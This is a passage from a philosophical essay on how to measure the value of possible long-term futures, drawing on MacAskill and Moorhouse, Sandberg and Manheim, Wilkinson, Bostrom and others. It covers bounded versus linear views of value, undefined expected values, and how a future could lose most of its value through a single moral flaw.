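But the value of extinction depends on when it happens. Extinction next year is plausibly worth nothing, but extinction after a billion wonderful years is not, so the zero has to be near-term extinction. Even the value of near-term extinction isn't obvious, because wild animals might survive us. In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that aliens might settle our part of the universe if people don't. If those aliens would use the galaxies well, much of what a best feasible future seems to add would happen anyway.

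Setting the zero at extinction doesn't work for some moral views. Strict negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering, so they may think a future with nobody left to suffer is at least as good as any other. Extinction is then as good as the best future, so the formula divides by zero and can't give common-sense utopia a score.

So extinction is a reasonable zero point for most people who think survival could be good, but "1% of the best possible" always means "1% of the way from extinction to the best possible".

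### Whose odds set the ceiling

The top of the scale depends on probabilities. It is set by a best feasible future, which is at the 99.99th percentile, so a better outcome with less than one chance in 10,000 may not raise it.

Informed people disagree about settling space by far more than it would take to change the maximum under this definition. Do the Math's *Space Case* (2025) reproduces an exchange between the blog's author and an astrophysicist who has written books touching on the subject, as a case study of "two extrema on the space question". But even a small disagreement can be enough. Suppose two people agree about what is valuable. Both hold a linear view, and both think that common-sense utopia is about as good as things can get without leaving the solar system. One puts the chance of filling the affectable universe with flourishing people at 0.011%, and the other at 0.009%, a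 difference of two in 100,000. For the first, that future sets the ceiling, and common-sense utopia scores about 1 in 10²². For the second, the ceiling is a single star system, and common-sense utopia is near-best.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would answer that neither person's odds are the right ones to use. They would instead use the probabilities of a well-informed observer, which they call "pseudo-objective". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists three ways to understand a probability: as someone's degree of belief, as an objective chance, or as the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. The observer's probabilities are something in between. Using them gives everyone with the same moral view the same maximum, but nobody knows what it is.

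When the maximum is uncertain, averaging fractions of different possible maximums can mislead us about which plan is best, although dividing every value by the same maximum can't. Suppose settling space is equally likely to be possible or impossible, and the best future is worth 1,000,000 if it's possible and 10 if it isn't.

| Plan | Value if settlement is possible | Value if it is impossible | Average value | Average share of the best |
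|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9 | 9 | 9 | About 45% |
| Ambitious | 100,000 | 1 | About 50,000 | 10% |

Someone who maximises the average share will choose the cautious plan, and someone who maximises the average value will choose the ambitious one. The cautious plan does well on average share only because its 9 units count for a great deal in the world where little is possible. To avoid this, people need to average the values first and then divide by one fixed benchmark. (A similar problem arises when people average across moral views, because each view can have its own scale.)

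### Whether there is a highest value at all

A maximum set by physics wouldn't depend on how likely anyone is to reach it. It would exist only if the value that people could create is finite. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that this value is finite, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, we can reach only a finite amount of matter. Time is limited too, since on current theories matter eventually decays and leaves nothing that could think or feel. Each cubic centimetre can also hold at most about 10⁶⁶ bits of information. The reachable universe can therefore take only finitely many forms. If the value of each form is an ordinary number, at least one form has the highest value.

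Sandberg and Manheim argue that people who think certain goods are infinitely better than others could use finite values instead. Suppose someone thinks that no number of blueberries could be worth a single banana. The Milky Way has enough mass for fewer than 10⁴⁶ blueberries, so valuing a banana at 10⁴⁶ blueberries leads to the same choices.

This works for choices between certain outcomes, but not for every gamble. If a banana were infinitely better, even a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of one would beat a guaranteed blueberry, whereas on the finite scale that chance is worth only a ten-thousandth of a blueberry. Sandberg and Manheim therefore also argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine a man who believes he has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. Even bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows wouldn't convince him that the money had arrived,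 so Sandberg and Manheim think it would be absurd for him to choose that gamble over a guaranteed dollar.

The example isn't very persuasive, because any particular sequence of 332 coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet a person who watches the tosses will easily believe that the sequence occurred. Sandberg and Manheim's actual cut-off is much lower, roughly one divided by the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, and it is harder to find a counterexample to that.

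They accept that physics might turn out to allow infinite value. In that case, any finite achievement would be "an exactly nil fraction" of what was possible. Common-sense utopia and 20 billion galaxies of flourishing people would both score zero, so the fractional standard couldn't distinguish between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's percentile helps because the best feasible future can still have a finite value if the chance of infinite value is below one in 10,000. Their ceiling is unstable because it depends on probabilities, but that dependence also keeps remote possibilities from making it infinite.

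### Larger universes

Even a finite maximum could far exceed the value achievable within the affectable universe. Wei Dai (2018), in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, suggests that our universe may be a simulation inside a much larger one. Our descendants might escape, or the simulators might let them out. They might also influence larger universes through their decisions without leaving this one. If so, filling every reachable galaxy with happy people might achieve only a tiny share of the possible value.

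Four years earlier, Dai had argued that we should care less about our universe's unused resources because the universe is relatively small. Imagine two people who think the universe is equally likely to support only about 10¹²⁰ computations or a number too large for anyone to write out. Tom wants as many good lives as possible, while Eve cares only about herself. They agree that Tom will pay Eve $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will pay Tom $100,000 if it is large. Tom is happy with this because money could do so much more good in a large universe. Someone torn between Tom's values and Eve's might act as if bound by such a deal. Since our universe seems to be the small kind, that person would now give little weight to Tom's values.

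That argument depends on a bargain that nobody made, and Dai acknowledges that people who share Tom's values may not accept it. Dai is also unsure whether the 2018 idea is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. In the post, Dai advises becoming better at philosophy before trying anything, since a mistake could waste more than an astronomical amount of value.

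These ideas change the maximum only for someone who gives them more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance. MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside dealings with simulators, trade with civilisations elsewhere in the multiverse and infinite value when they discuss what a utilitarian should aim for. That is reasonable in an essay, but their estimate that a flourishing Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of the best feasible value holds only if the maximum is no larger than they assume.

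### When the future has no average value

Even if every possible future has a finite value, there may be no such thing as their average. Decision theorists illustrate this with the Pasadena game, which Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), uses to introduce the problem. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the outcome is worth 2. If it takes two, the outcome is worth −2, then 8/3 for three, −4 for four, and so on. Multiplying each value by its probability gives

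1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the terms sum to about 0.69. With two negative terms after each positive one, they sum to about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. The outcomes have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson argues that the far future may have the same problem. Suppose civilisation spreads into many separate clusters, and the expansion of space eventually carries them so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found a new one. Life in the clusters may be good or bad on average. In a simplified version of this model, quadrupling the amount of value at stake only halves the chance of getting at least that much, so each quadrupling contributes twice as much to the expected value as the last. The good outcomes together contribute an infinite positive amount and the bad outcomes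 an infinite negative amount, so the overall expected value is undefined.

Giving this model any probability above zero leaves the whole future without an expected value. A person choosing between two breakfast cereals, with no reason to think that either would affect the far future differently, couldn't even conclude that the choices were equally good. Sandberg and Manheim's limits would solve the problem if they were certain, because a finite range of values always has an average. But Wilkinson's argument requires only a small chance that growth can continue without limit, and Sandberg and Manheim admit that they can't rule that out.

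One solution is to be sensitive to risk by giving extra value less weight as the totals become extreme. Wilkinson prefers to keep weighing all value equally and change how the average is calculated. Under Invariant Value Theory, we remove equal slices of probability from the best and worst ends of the range, average what is left, and take the limit as the slices shrink. If good and bad futures mirror each other exactly, the result is zero. The theory matches ordinary expected value wherever that exists, but the extended version Wilkinson needs for harder cases breaks the rule of independence.

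A percentile exists even when an average doesn't, so a particular future, such as common-sense utopia, can still have a definite share of the value of a best feasible future. But the average share that humanity can expect to achieve may not exist, and people need that number to compare plans.

### Futures that nobody can rank

The discussion so far assumes that, for any two futures, either one is better or they are equally good. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "a very substantive assumption", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires it.

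In one possible future, ten billion people have lives full of scientific discovery. In another, ten billion have lives full of love and music. Someone might think neither future is better, but they might not think the two are exactly equal, since giving everyone in the first future one more pleasant afternoon wouldn't make it better than the second.

A person like this may have no single score for common-sense utopia. They might prefer it to a gamble with less than a 20% chance of a best feasible future, prefer the gamble when the chance is above 70%, and have no view in between. Their score is then a range from 0.2 to 0.7, and the question of whether this future is mostly great has no answer. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the person could fill in these gaps without breaking the other rules. Each way of doing so would give a different score within the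 range.

A range of possible scores can still support a firm verdict. If a future's value is between one trillionth and one millionth of the maximum, it falls far short of the best anywhere in that range. A more serious problem arises if people can't rank the futures at the top. Finding the 99.99th percentile requires putting futures in order, and if the best scientific civilisation and the best artistic one can't be compared, there may be no single future to measure the others against.

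### What remains for the other two standards

Someone who applies the absolute standard can ignore the maximum. They can compare common-sense utopia directly with today's world and judge it better, regardless of whether physics allows infinite value or anyone will leave the solar system. They need a numerical scale only to say how much better it is.

They can't ignore incomparability, though. A person who thinks that creating happy people can't be compared with creating nobody may be unable to say whether common-sense utopia is better than extinction. Wilkinson's problem also affects them fully, because the sum that has no average is a sum of absolute value. If they choose plans by expected value, they have the same difficulty as people who use fractions.

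A threshold avoids that difficulty. As long as people can compare each future with common-sense utopia, the chance that the future will be at least that good is some number between 0 and 1, even if the future's average value is undefined. But a threshold ignores how far above or below it each future falls, which is the information that makes the average undefined. A threshold set as a share of the best loses part of this advantage, because it requires value to have an upper limit. The two people who put the chance of filling the universe at 0.011% and 0.009% would still disagree about whether common-sense utopia meets such a threshold.

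## Whether a small share of resources means a small share of value

Common-sense utopia uses one star system out of about 10²². On a linear view, it is worth almost nothing compared with a best feasible future, but on the bounded view in MacAskill and Moorhouse's worked example, it has 80% of that future's value. People who hold these views can agree about every physical fact and still disagree about how much value using the other stars could add.

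### Waste and loss

Economists can measure wasted resources without putting a number on value. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) sought to measure the "dead loss" in an economy that could make some people better off without making anyone worse off. His coefficient is the smallest fraction of the available resources that would keep everyone as satisfied as they are now. Suppose islanders harvest 100 tonnes of grain and lose some to rats. With better barns, they could eat just as well from 80 tonnes. The coefficient is 0.8, so they are wasting 20% of their grain.

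The islanders can't tell from this how much better their lives would be with the other 20 tonnes. The extra grain could save many of them if they are starving, but it would change very little if they already have more than they can eat.

The coefficient also covers only people who exist. If everyone in common-sense utopia already has all they want, one star system is enough to keep them satisfied, and the coefficient is about 1 in 10²². Yet an economist would call their situation optimal, because no use of the other stars could make any of them better off. Leaving those stars unused is a loss only if it matters that more people could have lived around them.

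### A millionth of the stars

Suppose a civilisation holds 10¹⁶ star systems and uses them as well as anyone could. That is a millionth of 10²², so on a linear view it achieves a millionth of the possible value.

On a logarithmic view, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value. Going from one system to ten is as big an improvement as going from 10²¹ to 10²². If value starts from zero at one system, there are 22 of these steps to the top, and the civilisation has climbed 16 of them:

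log₁₀(10¹⁶) / log₁₀(10²²) = 16/22 ≈ 73%.

So a guarantee of 10¹⁶ systems is as good as a gamble with a 73% chance of all 10²² and a 27% chance of only one.

But the 73% depends heavily on which amount of resources counts as zero value. A logarithm falls without limit as resources shrink to nothing, so an empty universe can't be the zero point, and we have to choose some positive amount instead. The table shows the results for four such amounts. The first is a hundred-billionth of a system, which is one person's share of common-sense utopia.

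| Resources worth zero | Score for one system | Score for 10¹⁶ systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person's share of a system | 33% | 82% |
| One system | 0% | 73% |
| 10¹⁰ systems | −83% | 50% |
| 10¹⁵ systems | −214% | 14% |

If extinction is also worth zero, then starting at one system makes common-sense utopia no better than extinction, which hardly anyone believes. On a linear view, the choice of starting point barely matters, since 10¹⁶ systems score about a millionth under all four.

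The logarithmic score is much less sensitive than the linear one to estimates of how many stars are reachable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, well below MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure. If only 10¹⁸ are reachable, the linear score for 10¹⁶ systems rises from a millionth to a hundredth, while a logarithmic score that is zero at one system rises only from 73% to 89%.

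Waste also reduces value less on the logarithmic view. If a civilisation controls all 10²² systems but has a Debreu coefficient of 0.1, it does no better than it could with a tenth of them. That loses 90% of the possible value on a linear view, but less than 5% on the logarithmic view, because a tenfold reduction is only one step out of 22.

### How much people want

Most of what people want for themselves requires far less than a galaxy's resources. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year, along with superb healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would require a world output of about $6 quadrillion, which is 50 to 75 times the output of 2017, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, but Bostrom and colleagues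 cite the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that output could double every year or even every month once machines match human intelligence.

In an economy like that, people could own a shrinking share and still become much richer. If humans went from owning everything to owning 1% while the economy grew ten-thousandfold, they would have a hundred times as much as before.

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if people can almost fully satisfy it with limited resources. If an extremely rich country could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1% of its output, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. Similarly, a government that cares only slightly about farm animals would allow factory farming while the country is poor, because the meat is cheap, but even that slight concern would lead it to end the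 practice once the country was rich enough.

This works for values that have a little support, no direct opposition and no obstacle except cost. If one group wants a planet to stay wild and another wants to build on it, more money won't satisfy both.

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) took the idea further with the example of an AI that controls 10¹¹ galaxies and mainly wants to fill them with paperclips. The AI also cares slightly about something that distant AIs could provide, so it has a reason to bargain with them, and a few of those AIs care slightly about humans. Bostrom multiplied several small fractions together and concluded that humans would still get a thousand galaxies, though his formula gives about a hundred. Even a hundred galaxies, a billionth of the total, would hold far more than everyone now alive would need.

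He said that only some parts of human values are satiable in this way. A person could have comfort, friendship and a long life with a tiny share of the universe's resources, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could always use more.

Even on a linear view, a small share of resources could also yield a still smaller share of value if others could get more out of the same resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could benefit far more than humans from each unit of resources, partly because a given amount could support many more of them. If humans held 1% of the resources and digital minds held the rest, the human share of value could be far below 1%.

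### What very rich people do with the rest

A person can have limited wants for themselves and unlimited aims for the world. Economists represent this with quasilinear utility, which *Beyond Existential Risk* writes as

U = f(x) + g(y).

Here *x* is what someone spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra dollar of *x* adds less than the one before, while each dollar of *y* adds the same amount.

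Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/10,000,000, where x is the number of dollars they spend on themselves and y is the number they give to others. The last dollar they spend on themselves adds 1/x, and each dollar they give adds one ten-millionth. They should therefore keep the first $10 million and give away everything above it. With $5 million they give nothing, with $20 million they give half, and with $1 billion they give 99%. If they cared about others a hundred times less, they would keep the first $1 billion, but with $100 billion they would still give away 99%.

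So if people in the future are millions of times richer than people today, even those who care only slightly about others could spend most of their money on helping them. But the argument shows only that most of the money goes to the desires that take the most to satisfy, and those needn't be moral. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives selfish examples, such as wanting a thousand more years of bliss, more copies of oneself, or more galaxies as collector's items. Someone may also want to be richer than everyone else. One person can satisfy that desire by coming first, but if many people have it, they can compete without limit. People who do spend on moral aims may also be mistaken about morality and, for example, keep building temples to their god.

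The evidence from today's rich is not encouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that yields $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Bostrom and colleagues put the average for the ten richest Americans at about 10%, which is still far below 99%. A billion dollars may not be enough to satisfy most people's selfish desires, but nobody knows how much would be.

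Most people would be content with a tiny share of the universe, but if utility is quasilinear, this doesn't show that value is bounded or that a tiny share holds most of the possible value. In the example, the person's own wants are nearly satisfied at $10 million, but giving another $10 million does as much good for others as giving the first. The value of the future may depend mostly on *g*, which we can't infer from people's contentment because that reflects *f*.

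This may affect how people divide up space. Those who mainly want common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave 20 billion other galaxies to people with a linear view, and both groups would get nearly everything they want. However, the Forethought essay warns that the timing of such a bargain matters. People who negotiate before they are rich may settle for enough to satisfy their own wants, but once they have that, they may want everything else too.

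### Why linear views are hard to satisfy

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which moral views make a mostly-great future easy to reach. They call a view easygoing if it counts many likely futures as mostly great, and fussy if it counts few, perhaps fewer than 1%. They judge likelihood by assuming that humanity survives and that nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the very best outcome.

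Linear views are fussy. On these views, the value of the universe at a large enough scale is the sum of the values of its parts, each assessed separately. A civilisation that uses 49% of the available resources perfectly and leaves the rest unused therefore falls just short of a mostly-great future. To reach one, a civilisation also has to put its resources to something close to their best use, since even a happy civilisation that fills every galaxy may get much less value from each star than it could have.

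Value could also grow faster than resources, so that doubling resources more than doubles value. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this view very implausible, and it would be even fussier. They also set aside views like the logarithmic one, on which extra resources add less and less value but total value has no ceiling. They think these are less plausible than bounded views, partly because without a ceiling there can always be a prize big enough to justify an extreme gamble.

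### A ceiling for the whole universe

The simplest bounded view sets an upper limit on the combined value of everything that exists. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes one version, bounded total utilitarianism, on which value always increases with the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives but never exceeds some limit.

For an illustration, count wellbeing in units of one common-sense utopia, and let a total of *T* units have the value

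T / (T + 0.25).

If nothing elsewhere has value, one star system has a value of 1/1.25 = 0.8, and no number of systems can have a value above 1. This matches MacAskill and Moorhouse's bounded example.

Now suppose that aliens are flourishing somewhere we can never reach. Humanity then adds to a total that is already large and much nearer the ceiling on value. The table shows the value humanity adds with one system, and with 10¹⁶ systems, as a share of what it could add with all 10²².

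| Flourishing systems elsewhere | Share from one system | Share from 10¹⁶ systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | About 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | Almost 100% |
| 10²² | 2 in 10²² | 2 in a million |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²² | 1 in a million |

In the last row, the bounded view gives the same scores as a linear one. Any short enough stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, and everything humanity could ever do covers only a very short stretch when there are 10³⁰ systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is probably our situation. The whole universe may be vastly larger than the part we can observe, or even infinite, so it very likely contains a huge number of other civilisations.

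The second row has another awkward implication. Learning that a hundred distant star systems are full of happy aliens would cut common-sense utopia's score from 80% to 1%, even though nothing in the utopia has changed and its people will never meet the aliens. Happy lives in the distant past would have the same kind of effect. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that the value of ancient societies or alien civilisations should matter to what is best for us to do today.

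### A ceiling on what humanity adds

To avoid this, someone can apply the ceiling only to the difference that humanity makes. Aliens then don't affect the score, and common-sense utopia can still get 80%.

This has a price. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 units, and people have to choose a plan without knowing which. Under the first plan, humanity adds 5 either way, so the universe ends up at 5 or 15. Under the second plan, humanity adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 4 if the rest is worth 10, so the universe ends up at 16 or 6. An even chance of 6 or 16 is plainly better than an even chance of 5 or 15. But if humanity's contribution has a low ceiling, adding 16 is hardly better than adding 5, while subtracting 4 is a serious loss. The view therefore favours the first plan, even though the second gives the universe better prospects. (Decision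 theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance.)

How good the best possible future is also matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports a common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Anyone who shares this intuition values common-sense utopia at least 0.1% as much as the best possible future. That minimum is vastly more than 1 in 10²², but far below the 50% that makes a future mostly great.

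If we replace the 0.25 in the formula with 999, common-sense utopia scores exactly 0.1%. About a thousand star systems are then enough for a mostly-great future, and a million score 99.9%. On this view, a future limited to a single star system has very little of the possible value, but one that uses one part in 10¹⁶ of the resources has nearly all of it. The ceiling also can't be too low, because if today's world were already close to it, the future could add little.

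### Counting goods and bads separately

A low ceiling on humanity's contribution doesn't by itself make a view easygoing, because that also depends on how the view counts suffering. It can convert goods and bads into value separately and add the results, or subtract the bads from the goods first and convert what is left.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future that has 10 units of goods and 1 of bads with another that has 5 of goods and none of bads. The first formula, with 0.25 in it, gives these values if a bad counts as much against a future as an equal good counts for it:

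| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 0.976 − 0.8 = 0.176 | 9/9.25 = 0.973 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 0.952 | 0.952 |

Counted separately, the first unit of bads does enormous damage, because the goods are near their ceiling and can't make up for it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is more natural to count goods and bads separately, but on that approach a mostly-great future requires near-perfection. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems, and all are wonderful except one, which is as bad as common-sense utopia is good. The goods come to almost exactly 1 and the bads to −0.8, so the whole future scores 0.2. Bads in one part out of 10²², equivalent to four millionths of a cent out of the world's roughly $400 trillion in wealth, are enough to stop it from being mostly great.

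The separate method also has the strange implication that making a thousand copies of a very good world could wipe out nearly all its value. Suppose common-sense utopia contains one unit of goods and a little unhappiness, amounting to 0.01 units of bads. It scores about 0.76. A thousand such societies contain 1,000 units of goods, worth almost 1, and 10 units of bads, worth −0.976, so together they score only 0.024. Even less suffering would have this effect if bads count for more than goods, or if only the value of goods is capped.

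### Counting them jointly

Subtracting the bads first makes the view easygoing. A civilisation with 10²² wonderful systems and one terrible one still scores almost exactly 1, and so does a civilisation in which a quarter of the systems are terrible.

But MacAskill and Moorhouse identify a problem they call scale tipping. If a million galaxies of terrible lives exactly cancel a larger number of galaxies of good lives, the total is zero, and the future is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the future's score to 0.8. It seems wrong that such a tiny change could turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one.

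A defender can reply that an exact balance on that scale will almost certainly never occur. But the joint method has a worse problem in more likely cases. In a universe with 10²² flourishing systems, turning a million empty systems into places of torment would lower the score by about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone who accepts the joint method should therefore prefer creating those places of torment to a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction.

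MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that few of the possible views are easygoing, since an easygoing view has to put an upper limit on value, apply that limit to humanity's contribution, set it low, and count goods and bads together. Each of these choices has drawbacks. But the number of possible views of each kind doesn't show how likely each kind is to be correct. Someone who is very sure that common-sense utopia is mostly great may reasonably treat that judgment as evidence for an easygoing view, since no other kind allows it.

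### Whether badness has a floor

So far, the formula has set a lower limit on the value of bads, matching the upper limit on the value of goods. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that there is no such lower limit. Its example is common-sense infernotopia, a future in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

Suppose this future is coming, and someone can build a machine that might prevent it. If the machine works, civilisation ends painlessly before the suffering starts. If it fails, there will be ten times as many suffering beings. If that would be ten times as bad, they should use the machine only when its chance of failure is below 10%, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. (The essay swaps the chances of success and failure in this condition, but this is clearly the intended meaning.) This condition seems at least fairly plausible.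 Few people would say that the extra victims hardly matter because things were already so bad, although many would say something similar about making a wonderful society ten times larger.

A floor also has ugly consequences. If goods and bads are counted separately, then once the bads are near the floor, adding any amount of further torture makes the total almost no worse, so it would be worth doing for a small amount of happiness. If they are counted jointly, then when the total is near the floor, one should accept a 50–50 gamble between vastly more torture and just enough happiness to cancel the existing suffering.

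But if value has a ceiling and no floor, survival itself may be bad in expectation. Let common-sense utopia be close to the ceiling, at about 1, and suppose one infernal star system is at least as bad as that is good. With 10²² systems, the worst future is then worth −10²² or less. Even if every other future reached the ceiling, a probability *q* of the worst one would give survival an expected value of at most

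(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × 10²²,

which is negative whenever *q* is above about 1 in 10²². It's hard to see how anyone could be confident that the chance is so small. Anyone who holds this view might therefore have to favour extinction, unless they think that aliens would settle our part of the universe instead and do even worse.

On a linear view where the worst future is as bad as the best is good, much more has to go wrong before survival is bad in expectation. If all other futures averaged only a tenth of the best future's value, the worst would need a probability above 9%.

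This result is uncomfortable for someone who adopted a ceiling to stop a tiny chance of an enormously good outcome from determining their choices, because without a floor, a tiny chance of an enormous disaster will determine them instead.

### Replies for a defender of bounded value

The most promising reply in defense of the separate method is that one part in 10²² is still a whole star system, one as bad as common-sense utopia is good. If it has as many people as common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people there are in misery, far more than are alive today. Someone could reasonably say that a future with so many victims isn't mostly great, however many others are happy. People who object to calling common-sense utopia a tiny fraction of the best should be equally wary of calling this suffering a tiny fraction of the whole.

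To handle the remaining case, the thousand copies of a slightly imperfect utopia, a defender can subtract the bads from the goods within each life before counting across lives. A person with a few sad days in a wonderful life then adds only to the goods, and a thousand copies of common-sense utopia add nothing to the bads as long as everyone's life is worth living. The view is still sensitive to wretched lives, because even a minute proportion of 10³³ people would be a great many.

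They could also accept a floor but put it far below the ceiling. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's made-up examples, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000. Survival is then good in expectation if the chance of the worst future is below about 1 in 10,000 and the other futures are close to the ceiling. That condition is much easier to meet than 1 in 10²², though it isn't obviously met. The floor also still means that extra torture barely lowers a future's value once things are bad enough.

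Someone who prefers a ceiling for the whole universe can question how much value there is elsewhere. If intelligent life is so rare that humanity is alone, the first row of the table applies, and common-sense utopia scores 80%. But that verdict would depend on a fact about places nobody can observe, and by the table's figures, a hundred flourishing systems anywhere would overturn it.

Finally, a defender needn't be certain that value is bounded. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe someone who divides their confidence equally among three views, a linear one that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded ones that each give it 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which is just enough for common-sense utopia to count as a mostly-great future.

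But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that implausible because of what it would have implied around the 1920s, when cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. Someone who still treated that future as worth exactly 1 would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about things of a fixed size, such as how to improve life on Earth. Learning that there is more to gain would be a very odd reason to all but ignore the view on which the gains are largest. On the methods of comparison that MacAskill and Moorhouse find most plausible, the gap between extinction and the best feasible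 future matters more on the linear view than on either bounded one, which brings the average for common-sense utopia back down.

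## Whether one flaw can cost most of a future's value

On a linear view, a civilisation can fill every reachable galaxy with happy people and still miss most of the possible value. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even very pleasant futures could easily fall short in quality. Such a shortfall can matter even to someone who doesn't care how many people there are, since even a society on a single planet can get something important wrong.

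### Losing one part of what people value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He thought the future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whoever or whatever shapes it inherits human values in detail. Those values have many parts, and he argued that losing just one could sometimes ruin everything.

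Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings people enjoy most without caring whether they correspond to anything real, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends when it had done neither. A mind without consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he wasn't sure this was possible. He added that more than one such loss would be this disastrous, though not every one.

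The examples aren't equally convincing. Almost everyone would agree that a universe without consciousness is worth little or nothing. But someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might be quite happy with a future in which one superb experience repeats forever.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fairly robust once an agent has them in full, but that defining them is fragile. One reply there points out that a world can produce a lot of something without aiming for it, as ours does with carbon dioxide. Beings who didn't care about novelty for its own sake might still create plenty of it while pursuing other things.

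### Mistakes that happy people might not notice

Yudkowsky worried about minds that lack some human value. But the people of common-sense utopia like variety, have real friends and are conscious, so any serious flaw in their society must be one they could easily overlook or wouldn't mind. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several such flaws.

One is choosing the wrong size of population. On the total view, a population's value is everyone's wellbeing added together. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Suppose the same resources could support either of these societies, and the critical level is 12. (The numbers are made up.)

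| Society | People | Wellbeing of each | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 100 | 100 billion | 88 billion |
| Large | 100 billion | 10 | 1,000 billion | −200 billion |

On the total view, the small society has only a tenth of the large one's value. On the critical-level view, the large society is worse than having no people at all. The people in either society could be glad to be alive and see nothing wrong. The length of lives matters similarly, because a critical-level view could give negative value to a future full of happy but short-lived beings.

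Society could also treat digital minds badly, and they may one day far outnumber biological people. If humans own them, as they own software today, the digital minds might enjoy their lives but still be much worse off than they could have been. Owning them might also be wrong in itself. If death is bad in itself, shutting them down could be an enormous loss. Common-sense utopia could have any of these problems, even though it has very little suffering among non-biological beings. But if digital minds get full rights, they could soon outvote everyone else, and someone who thinks human values have special importance might see that as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

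People may also have the wrong idea of what makes a life go well. The main theories say that it is pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today it hardly matters which is right, because money, education and health usually make a life better on all three views. A civilisation that can design new kinds of beings will have to choose between them. It could fill the galaxies with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or personal growth, which might be worth almost nothing if knowledge and friendship matter. Filling them with rich human lives might be a tremendous waste if only experience matters.

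MacAskill and Moorhouse list many other possible errors. People might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, create huge numbers of nearly identical lives when diversity matters, or let whoever gets to other star systems first keep them. On most of these issues, no option is safe on every reasonable view.

Someone who applies the absolute standard can condemn a society for wronging its digital minds. But if a society's people live wonderful lives and never build happiness machines, that is a loss only compared with what was possible.

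### Flaws in the world today

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that large moral errors are normal. Since people began farming, most have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. These wrongs often weren't obvious at the time, even to the victims. MacAskill and Moorhouse blame prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources.

They think that, on most moral views, the present should also count as a catastrophe. Someone who opposes abortion sees more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Someone who cares equally about people in every country sees millions of children die each year from easily preventable diseases. Many religious believers think most people follow the wrong faith or none. Environmentalists see the destruction of species and ecosystems, and socialists see extreme inequality.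 To see a catastrophe here, these people only have to think the world has lost a significant share of the value it could have had, not that it is worse than extinction or even getting worse.

The history is good evidence that people can live with a grave wrong and not notice it, so a pleasant future could easily contain one. The survey of present-day views is weaker evidence, because the views contradict each other. An atheist, for example, doesn't think widespread atheism makes the world any worse. The survey shows that whatever people do will be wrong according to somebody's moral view, but not how much value the world loses according to whichever view is correct.

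### Multiplying the factors

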